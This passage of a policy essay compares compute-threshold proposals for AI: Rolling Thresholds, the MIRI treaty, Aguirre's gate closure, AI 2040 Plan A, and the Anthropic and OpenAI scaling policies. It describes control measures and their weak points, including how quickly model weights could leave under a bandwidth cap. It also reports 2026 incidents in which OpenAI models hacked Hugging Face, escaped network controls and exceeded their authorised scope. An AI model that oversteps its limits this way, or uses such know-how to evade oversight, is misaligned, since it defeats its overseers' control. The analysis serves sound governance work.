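If S is $10 billion and O is $3 billion, a company with an 80 percent chance of approval expects $8 billion from obeying, so it obeys. If the chance falls to 25 percent, it expects only $2.5 billion and does better outside. The incentive to obey is therefore weakest when models are so dangerous that the regulator refuses most of them, which is when obedience matters most. O is also larger for a company that sells mainly in its home country. The author expects few countries to want to push the frontier on their own, and doesn't expect China to leap ahead if the United States doesn't. If another country did jump ahead, the author would probably amend the plan.

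Models that a company uses only internally are harder to control, because the company needs approval only to sell a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, including for AI research. This brings back some of the race that the shared calendar was meant to end. The company that finished in February can't sell its model until December, but it can use the model to help design the next one four months before a rival that finished in June. A waiting period before internal use would address this, but the plan doesn't include one.

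The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the US Congress, has the same weakness. It would prohibit companies from deploying systems that don't comply, but it defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that this prohibition has no effect on a model that never leaves its developer. The bill would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would need to know which company to ask. A company could run a very capable system internally for years before a whistleblower or an eventual release revealed it. It is an open question whether the EU's law covers internal use at all, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

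*Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, for example inside the company, first among five challenges for any system of approval. As a remedy, it would require the regulator to authorise a large run before training starts and then monitor it, and it calls for urgent research on tracking and detecting the use of computing power. Rolling Thresholds already has a legal limit on training, so a regulator with such tracking could enforce the limit even against secret runs. But enforcement would then depend on chip records, and access to the market would add little. Even good records wouldn't stop a company from using a legally trained model internally while it waits for approval.

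### Competition, pauses and central control

Larks says the plan combines most of the economic benefits of competition, most of the thinking time a pause would give, and most of the oversight of a Manhattan Project (a single government-run effort to build advanced AI).

The claim about competition is the strongest. Several companies would usually have approved models on sale at once, competing on price and quality. Customers would wait longer for some models, up to ten months if a company finishes one in February. Society would still get a new generation every round.

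Yearly rounds allow less time to think than they seem to, because outside researchers get no gap between generations of models. Better algorithms also make each step larger, so the tests have to cover a bigger jump. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, tripling raw compute raises effective compute ninefold.

The regulator can compare all the submitted models side by side, which no outsider can do today. But it sees them only after training, and it has no say over how companies use them internally or how they are used later. Companies can often improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer before it answers, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this undermines rules that focus on the size of training runs. The plan's author lists this problem first among the plan's weaknesses and asks whether approval should also cover how a model is run.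 It probably should, because otherwise a company could submit a model set to think briefly and then sell it set to think for days.

### Objections from readers

A sympathetic reader thought most of the difficulty was in finding the political will and verifying compliance between countries. The author agreed about political will, but had heard people say they didn't know what to push for, and wanted to offer a proposal that would damage people's interests less than a total pause.

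Another reader rejected the plan's whole picture of training costs and danger. Larks took this to mean that dangerous progress could come from better algorithms on modest amounts of compute, and that algorithms are easy to steal. Larks conceded that the plan doesn't regulate algorithms. Larks trusts regulators to control total compute and to run tests that somebody has already designed, but not to recognise a new algorithmic advance. Regulators can also rank and limit amounts of compute, which they can't do with ideas. Larks agreed that the plan has little on theft and that the problem deserves work. The reader answered that governments can't enforce anything much more complicated than chip export controls, and suggested voluntary contracts under which AI inspectors would check each party while protecting its privacy.

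The author is probably right about what regulators can do, but that doesn't reduce the risk the plan leaves uncovered. A third reader described how this could happen. A company just below the limit discovers a technique that cuts the resources needed for existing tasks by a factor of 10 to 100. It gains a huge commercial lead and is tempted to keep going and use the results internally without ever submitting a model.

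The same reader expected the regulator to impose an unlimited pause in practice, since any model close to superintelligence would be at least somewhat dangerous. The plan is meant to prevent this by announcing the tempo in advance, establishing a habit of approval and requiring the regulator to keep to the schedule. It doesn't specify what happens if 31 December passes without a decision. The FDA's history shows how much the time allowed can matter. According to *Certified Safe*, the 1938 law gave the agency only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 after another drug disaster. Rolling Thresholds allows almost exactly the same 180 days. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an overworked regulator would let through models that nobody has finished testing. Otherwise, its delays would produce the unlimited pause.

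## International agreements whose limits can be raised: the MIRI draft and AI 2040

Rolling Thresholds gives the decision to one American regulator and relies on the American market to get other countries to follow. Two other proposals would have the United States and China decide together. Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty that bans large training runs until the world knows how to build superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at every kind of thinking) without disaster. The AI Futures Project has written a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the two countries stop all training for about six months and then let AI become more capable under joint supervision. Both groups expect the limit to rise one day, but the treaty makes raising it difficult, while the scenario requires several increases within about a decade.

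### A ban at 10^24 FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The weights of many are public, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it can limit how much people change them.

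The training thresholds fit the rules on chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must keep it in a monitored facility. Someone training on 16 H100s outside such a facility would need about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24.

The ban deliberately starts below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Setting the compute limit low leaves some margin in case algorithms improve. To preserve that margin, they would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and inspectors would check that monitored runs use only techniques from an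 approved list. As a precedent for a limit below what already exists, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

### Who can change the numbers

The United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. A technical body under a Director-General does the daily work and can propose raising or lowering the thresholds. Either country can veto a proposed change. The Director-General can also change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, which requires both countries' consent.

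The MIRI draft does not limit emergency changes to lowering the thresholds, though it is hard to think of a security risk that raising them would reduce. The most likely one is a race against a secret project, but that is also when a hurried increase would be most dangerous. The draft should probably rule out emergency increases explicitly.

Suppose someone discovers a prompting method on 1 March that makes models perform as if they had been trained with three times the compute. The approved list covers training techniques but not prompting, so the Director-General lowers the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. On 31 March one of the two governments, whose companies like the new method, declines to approve the cut. The threshold returns to 10^24 FLOP, and the best model a company may lawfully train is now better than it was in February.

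Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. It does, but it also lets either government block a reduction in the limit. Either one can therefore loosen the limit in practice by refusing to lower it as methods improve.

Other countries must obey the thresholds but have no vote on them. They may recommend amendments, which the Council need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. A country may withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it must give up or disable its large chip clusters when it leaves. If it then starts a banned project, the remaining members may respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. A threat to withdraw is therefore unlikely to get the limit raised unless the United States or China makes it.

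### What evidence would justify a rise

The technical body tests models that companies have trained within the limits and uses the results to judge whether to revise the thresholds. Such tests might show that a model trained with 10^23 FLOP has become dangerous, which would justify a lower limit. But they can't show that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be safe.

Scher and colleagues have much more demanding conditions in mind for lifting the restrictions altogether. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in their field and an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Scher and colleagues would also want strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a single, cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

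These conditions are sensible, but their details are unsettled, and the articles on changing thresholds don't refer to them. No one is assigned to certify that the conditions hold. In the staircase described at the beginning, L_0 is 10^24 FLOP, E_1 is a sketch, and there is no L_1. A government that only wanted to argue that 10^25 FLOP had become safe would have to build its case from scratch and present it to a partner with a veto.

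The technical body may also authorise particular runs above the ban's threshold for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe, subject to the same veto. These exemptions would probably come long before any general rise in the limit, and the safety evaluations could provide evidence about larger models that researchers couldn't otherwise get.

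The staged implementation doesn't fill the gap either, because most of it concerns how to introduce the ban. It has six stages, which Scher and colleagues offer as one possible path and not as a recommendation:

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure lines between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and notify each other before large training runs.
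3. They negotiate the ban and test ways of verifying what chips are doing.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world works on alignment and on the social and political problems that superintelligence would bring.
6. The world applies the solutions and builds superintelligence safely.

A halt this long needs defending, since five years might already reduce the risk substantially. Scher and colleagues reply that five years might not be enough, and that leaders who have prepared for a halt of decades can still end it early if alignment turns out to be easier than expected. This is a good reason to prepare for a long halt, but it applies equally to an agreement with intermediate levels, in which the limit might rise to 3 × 10^24, for example, after a specified body of work on models below that level. Scher and colleagues would presumably answer that nobody knows which increase would be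 the fatal one.

### Aguirre's gate closure

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute puts the limit a thousand times higher. His example of a "gate closure", in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, prohibits training above 10^27 FLOP and running a model faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. That speed is roughly the maximum for 100,000 H100s, and a cluster that fast would take 116 days to perform 10^27 operations. A limit on running models addresses a gap in Rolling Thresholds, which doesn't control how long a model runs on a problem once it is on sale. But Aguirre limits only the speed, not the total computation, so a model could still run on a problem for a very long time.

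Under Aguirre's proposal, the US government first asks companies to stop runs that might exceed the limit. The US then introduces registration and chip controls, and later an international agency sets limits by agreement with its member countries. The agency can lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms. It can also raise the limit if that is "safe and advisable". Aguirre suggests this should require roughly provable safety guarantees, so even a good ordinary safety case would not be enough. Developers do need an approved safety case before deploying a system below the limit that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

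This test is clearer than anything in the MIRI draft, but it may be impossible to pass, because nobody today can prove much about the behaviour of a large neural network. The limit can also be lifted for a reason unrelated to safety. During negotiations, the United States would tell other countries that it may lift its own pause if they refuse to take similar steps. The threat gives them a reason to cooperate, but if it fails, the limit disappears just when several countries are racing.

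### How capability rises in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project offers Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. When the scenario came out in July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it enough to be ready.

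According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the deal starts with each country publicly declaring its computing infrastructure and the whole world stopping new training runs. A long negotiation follows. For about six months in 2029, the scenario's world therefore looks much like the one in the MIRI draft.

In the scenario, training resumes in the early 2030s. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that companies go on training and selling models, but in data centres that both countries audit and under a "moving capabilities ceiling". Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the best human experts, and vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment for years. The scenario speculates that by about 2040 people might trust the AIs enough to put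 them in charge of things like nuclear weapons.

*AI 2040* sets no numerical ceiling. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* lists a "capabilities schedule" among the matters that the two governments still have to agree on, including which capabilities are too dangerous and when some risk is worth accepting. The plan is more definite that growth should come mostly from hardware. Companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and the Consortium (the countries in the deal) decides which ones are too dangerous to use. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique published by Forethought, Tom Davidson quotes the plan's forecast that the world's stock of computing power will grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, then by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year until 2040.

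The safety rationale for relying on hardware is that a very large model that reasons in ordinary language leaves a record people can read, while a smaller, more efficient one might reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't understand.

Plan A also gives reasons not to go too slowly. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse, and Alexander observes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A estimates that inspectors would find about 98.5 percent of all AI chips, and that a government secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would improve until someone could train a dangerous model on hardware too small to find. The plan therefore tries to finish within a decade or two.

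This puts something like a deadline on a ceiling that depends on safety evidence. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, note that the pause at the top-expert level may continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so on paper the ceiling doesn't rise without the evidence. But if the plan is right about treaties and hidden chips, each extra year of waiting is riskier than the last, and reviewers in 2039 would be under great pressure to find the evidence good enough.

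### Safety cases that outsiders can check

Plan A requires a company to make a safety case before it deploys a model, and it lets an unusually large number of people challenge that case. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* describes "total research transparency", under which companies immediately publish almost all their algorithms, code and documentation but keep the model weights secret. Anyone can buy computing time inside the research data centres and run experiments on half-trained models. Without this transparency, the plan argues, officials would depend for technical advice on employees of the companies they were regulating. The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that", summarises the attraction.

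Covert projects can also read the research. The authors guess, very roughly, that 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 14 percent if researchers and auditors were confined to sealed facilities. They accept this because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects.

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this was backwards, because free publication makes a field advance, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge. American and Chinese officials would monitor each other's laboratories from inside. Another reader asked what would happen if those laboratories found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, since both governments would know the method and each could use it without the other finding out. The commenter replied that this would still be very bad news, but that secrecy would have gained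 some time. That seems fair, but secrecy doesn't help anyone judge a safety case.

For the expert-level AIs of the mid-2030s, the safety case rests mainly on control, meaning that the AIs couldn't do much harm even if they tried. Guards search for USB drives on people leaving the data centres. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the models do and report anything suspicious to humans. Researchers also deliberately create misaligned models under tight security to test whether the models can escape. Alexander adds that the network connection is so slow that a model would need decades to copy its weights out.

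That last claim depends on the size of the model. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* caps outgoing data at about 1 megabyte per second. A petabyte would take 32 years to leave at that rate, but 10 terabytes, enough for ten trillion parameters at one byte each, would take less than four months. Everything that leaves also goes into a public database, so someone might notice the transfer, but a safety case for a small model would have to rely more on that detection than on the slow connection.

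None of these measures would contain a superintelligence, as Alexander acknowledges, so the ceiling stops below that level. For the same reason, success at one level is weak evidence that the next is safe. Ten years without an escape would show that the measures can contain AIs at the level of human experts, but the next rise requires evidence that the AIs don't need to be contained at all.

### Permits for chips and robots

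Plan A also limits the quantity of chips and robots. AI-enabled industry may operate only in special economic zones under joint monitoring, and countries cap the growth of chip and robot production at fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion H100s. Companies need tradable permits, and demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs around $200,000.

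Trading permits changes who has the robots but not how many there are. If a carmaker holds 10,000 permits and a hospital chain would put the robots to better use, the chain can buy the permits, and the inspector still only has to compare the number of robots with the number of permits. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the proceeds of cap-and-trade pay for a citizens' dividend, which people will need because only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

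A limit of fourfold growth a year still allows a 256-fold increase over four years. Rodriguez and Cox give a slower rate of one doubling a year (0.3 orders of magnitude), which is closer to the plan's forecast for computing power in the later 2030s. Either rate restrains an economy that would otherwise grow faster, but neither does much to limit how capable a single model may be. The capability ceiling sets that limit, while the computing power that could be used to exceed it keeps growing.

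### What happens if the deal fails

Davidson calls this accumulation "dry tinder". Plan A is meant to avert an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software and each improvement speeds up the next. Davidson uses the plan's own estimate that every tenfold increase in computing power makes such an explosion about five times as fast. If compute has grown by n orders of magnitude since the deal began, the explosion would therefore be about 5^n times as fast.

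Compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year for three years, which is about 2 OOM in total. By the start of 2033 it has therefore grown about 100-fold, and an explosion would be 5^2 = 25 times as fast. One more year at 0.7 OOM and six at around 0.2 add nearly 2 OOM, so by 2040 the factor is 5^4 = 625, which Davidson rounds to 600. The last column below assumes that tenfold compute only doubles the speed, to show how much the results depend on the fivefold estimate.

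| Year the deal fails | Compute compared with 2030 | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 | Length if tenfold compute only doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1× | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100× | 15 days | 3 months |
| 2040 | 10,000× | 14 hours | 23 days |

Even in the last column, governments would have only weeks to react by 2040. Software adds to the risk along with hardware, because a country that leaves the deal can immediately use every algorithm that the Consortium has published and banned. Each year, more countries and companies acquire enough hardware and software to start an intelligence explosion, so each has more reason to fear that another will.

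How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson reasons that if an explosion was already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it faster can't make things much worse. But if the risk of extinction was 10 percent and a shortage of computing power would have prevented any explosion, the deal could raise the risk substantially by supplying the missing compute. His calculation leaves out what people learn in the meantime. A two-week explosion in 2033, after three years of much better alignment research, might be safer than a one-year explosion in 2030.

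The plan's answer to this problem is mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted messages. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centres and stop sending the messages.

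Davidson doubts that this would work. By 2033 the victim may have only days to detect a violation, and the violator could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for holes in the monitoring. The victim would have to destroy the violator's data centres just as quickly, but the violator may have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops to defend them. A third power makes enforcement harder. If Europe spread its data centres between sites within reach of America and sites within reach of China, neither country could destroy all of them alone, and China and Europe could cheat together.

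His main worry is that the victim wouldn't want to retaliate. Under nuclear deterrence, a country holds back because it fears the response, but this plan requires a country to strike even though it knows its own data centres will be destroyed in return. It would also have to strike the violator's chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy, because otherwise the violator could soon rebuild.

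China has an especially weak incentive to carry out the threat of mutual destruction. In the scenario, it has 20 percent of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States has 35 percent. Each country also stores a reserve that the other can't destroy, sized in proportion to its share before the deal, which was 8 percent for China and 80 percent for the United States. Mutual destruction would therefore take China from more than half of America's computing power to a tenth. A Chinese leader who catches the Americans cheating can do better by racing, unless he is convinced that a fast explosion would be a catastrophe for everyone. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide to bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy most of both countries' economies.

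### Raising the ceiling through software instead

Davidson's alternative is to ban new chip factories and additional computing power, and let capability rise slowly through better software. Much less computing power would then accumulate that could fuel a sudden jump in capability. The drawback, which he calls "a big deal", is that capability would come from smaller models that reason in neuralese, which people can't read, whereas Plan A would use huge models whose reasoning people can follow. Covert projects could also obtain software more easily than data centres. He would address this partly through better security and partly by favouring algorithms that work only at very large scale.

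He isn't sure which approach is safer, but thinks the world should begin with software because that choice is easier to reverse. If neuralese turns out to be unsafe, governments can permit more data centres. But if they start with hardware and find that they can't verify the deal, they have to persuade people to demolish expensive data centres and factories. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone who worked on the scenario favours something similar. Heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power would also slow algorithmic research, and the commenter thinks that in many cases these restrictions alone could provide an extra 15 to 30 years.

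The argument about reversibility is persuasive, but the software route makes the ceiling much harder to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, so both governments can check that hardware growth is following a timetable. Under Davidson's approach, the number of chips is fixed and all the growth comes from algorithms. Inspectors then have the same trouble measuring algorithmic gains as a regulator who corrects a compute timetable, and they also have to stop companies from using new algorithms too soon. The governments would have to trust each other's research laboratories or watch them very closely.

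Davidson also worries that Plan A would strengthen China, which is well behind in compute and algorithms today and would have nearly caught up by the time any deal collapsed. He still supports the plan's basic idea because he thinks it reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

### When the two governments disagree

The two governments will disagree about what to permit long before anybody bombs a data centre. *AI 2040* describes one such dispute, over continual learning, which would let an AI learn on the job from fairly little data. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031, and people all over the world notice quickly because research is public. The method could be worth an enormous amount of money, but safety cases depend on studying a model before it is deployed, and they would no longer be valid if the model picked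 up new abilities afterwards. The method would also help covert projects.

In AI 2040, Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators and independent risk assessors want a ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other on the phone until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. Regulators then work out the details. In general, AI 2040 predicts a ban on any practice that a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, considers unsafe.

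The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this isn't a procedure. Countries sign agreements so that they have fewer things to fight over, as members of the World Trade Organization do when they accept its system for settling disputes. Under Plan A, they would give a rival the power to wreck their economy without knowing how they would settle smaller disputes. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". There is also little reason to expect the side that can threaten more effectively to decide wisely. The scenario's Consortium does decide wisely, but the critic can't tell whether this is a prediction or a hope.

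One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better idea. He thought that even muddling through case by case, with public research and mutual vulnerability, would be a significant improvement on the present. The critic answered that the lack of structure would keep governments from signing in the first place. The critic also argued that radar shows both sides when nuclear missiles are in the air, whereas the sign of a dangerous AI project might be a panel of experts who disagree. That would make it easier to trigger the destruction by mistake or for reasons unrelated to AI.

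The critic is right that something is missing, but goes too far in claiming that any procedure acceptable to the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China. The MIRI draft's procedure for deciding what to permit treats the two countries alike: a technique that isn't on the approved list stays off it if either country objects. The draft also has a formal process for complaints, which mostly concerns cheating. The accused country must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and then the Council takes it up. Because the Council needs consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

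Under that rule, the Chinese company in the 2031 dispute might already have broken the ban on research. If it hadn't, its method would still be illegal in any training run above 10^22 FLOP. The United States wouldn't have to negotiate to keep it illegal, and China would have to show that continual learning is safe. In *AI 2040*, by contrast, the United States has to obtain a ban, and the passage does not say what the company may do with its discovery until then.

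A veto would cause more trouble for Plan A than for the MIRI draft, because a government could stall every rise in the limit while treaties weaken and hidden projects catch up. But Plan A could restrict the veto to new methods. The two governments could agree at the outset on how fast computing power may grow, so that neither can hold up that growth later, and still require both signatures before anyone uses an algorithm that changes what a safety case has to prove. They would still argue about which algorithms meet that test, and some of those arguments would probably reach the presidents.

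## Company safety policies: what happened when evidence was required before scaling

No government has yet imposed a ceiling like the ones in these proposals. AI companies have applied something similar to themselves since 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI each published rules for when they would stop and strengthen their safeguards before going further. The rules are voluntary, and the company that wants to go further also judges the evidence, but these are the only ceilings tied to safety evidence that have a track record. The most informative part of that record comes from the second half of 2026, when OpenAI built a model that reached the top level of the company's own scale.

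### Anthropic's original rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the first version, from September 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, the 2024 version required ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for models with more dangerous abilities, such as helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or doing AI research autonomously.

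Under the original policy, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. If the tests found abilities that called for the next safety level, the company would have to pause scaling unless that level's safeguards were already in place.

Suppose Anthropic last tested a model at 10^26 FLOP of effective compute and is now training one that will reach 10^27. The next test is due at 4 × 10^26. If the results aren't alarming, training can run to the end, because the following test isn't due until 1.6 × 10^27. OpenAI's first policy called for more frequent tests, at least one every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. In this example, that means tests at 2, 4 and 8 × 10^26.

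*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that the difference could matter because a dangerous capability might emerge between two of Anthropic's tests. In-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, and one that is dangerous might need a threefold increase or less.

Both policies also had a weaker default than a staircase, which requires a company to show that going higher is safe. The policies let a company keep scaling as long as its tests didn't find danger, so a test that missed a dangerous ability had the same effect as one that correctly found none.

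In May 2025 the rule led Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards, but did not stop training or release. The company could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it put them in place and released the model.

### A pause that depends on the competition

Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now begins with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a roadmap for safety work and rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them. The safety levels have moved to an appendix, and another appendix covers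 commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic mainly argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also promised to be more transparent and accountable about its decisions. Critics could reply that the company had withdrawn the most valuable part of the policy. Transformer headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* had praised policies of this kind for making development depend on risk assessments "in a prespecified way", but it is hard to specify in advance whether a lead is "significant".

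The new condition also makes a pause least likely when a race is close. If two companies are a month apart and both discover that their safeguards are inadequate, both would continue under this rule because neither has a significant lead. A company a year ahead would pause, but it would also lose the least by doing so.

Anthropic is probably right that a lone pause achieves little if competitors quickly catch up, and it is better to know this in advance than to rely on a promise the company would break under pressure. But by this argument, a unilateral ceiling can't hold when rivals are close behind, which is when people would most want it to. Anthropic can still choose to stop, and it has since postponed a training run by at least six weeks. However, other companies and governments can't plan around a voluntary choice the way they could around a rule. The rules also change quickly, and by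 8 July Anthropic's policy had already reached version 3.4.

### What OpenAI promised to do at Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches Critical, safeguards must also meet that standard during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

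A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and exploit them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI promises to halt development at the Critical level until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once the company has written down the safeguards and controls it needs, even if it hasn't built them. The framework's general rule is stricter because it requires safeguards that reduce the risk enough during development, but OpenAI decides what is enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them.

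This version of the framework also ties testing mainly to deployment rather than to a fixed increase in compute. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release and any internal agent that substantially advances the frontier. It tests a model partway through development if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguard requirements if a rival developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to prove that it is.

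Suppose OpenAI requires safeguards that block 95 percent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50 percent. OpenAI could then lower its own standard to 60 percent if it thought this would add little to the danger the rival had already created. The least careful company therefore helps determine how careful the others must be. A rate limit has a similar weakness, because an illegal training run can raise the baseline for everyone else. The requirement that a change add little to overall risk offers some protection, but it becomes easier to meet as the world becomes more dangerous, because each further lapse adds proportionally less.

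OpenAI didn't cite this clause when it released Astra. But even without it, the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient.

### From the Hugging Face break-in to GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next few months, OpenAI stopped some of its work several times, for different reasons and with different effects.

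| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI found or decided | Effect on training | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Its models had broken into Hugging Face | Some work stopped at once; some frontier training stopped for two weeks | Part of the reason for delaying Astra |
| 7 August | It couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical | Astra work stopped if it didn't meet new security rules | Release waited for stronger safeguards |
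| 18 August | It wanted more evidence of alignment | The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August | Release still pending |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical | No new stop | Access to advanced cyber abilities restricted |
| 3 September | Astra's safeguards were sufficient | No new stop | Astra released |
| 20 September | A model in training had got past network controls | The strongest models' training and testing stopped for 11 days | No general halt to releases |
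| Late September | GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope | No stop reported | Planned release shelved |

An accident prompted the July stop, not a capability threshold. OpenAI explains in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra had no part in the break-in and that it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High and not Critical. The framework therefore didn't require it to halt development. OpenAI still paused research-cluster work that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access, and checked each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

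On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It specified stricter security controls and paused only the Astra work that didn't yet meet them, which fits the narrow reading of the halt clause. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, says that people couldn't proceed with their workloads until the requirements were met.

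Eleven days later, OpenAI still had a significant number of workloads on hold and was moving safety research to the new systems first. The new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitored (inference means running a model, as opposed to updating it). The company also held back its largest planned RL run while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. Of all the stops, this one comes closest to a staircase, because OpenAI required evidence from smaller runs before allowing the largest one.

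OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, so the finding confirmed a level the company had already prepared for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that the company had reduced the risk enough to release the model, with advanced cybersecurity work limited to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

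OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it was still promising a revision, although it knew that Astra might already have reached Critical. A company that sets its own rules can postpone such a revision without outside approval.

On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a misconfiguration in OpenAI's domain name system, which translates internet addresses, and gained limited internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It also built a "Control Room" that can stop further model outputs in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. Product work continued during the pause, and on 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra.

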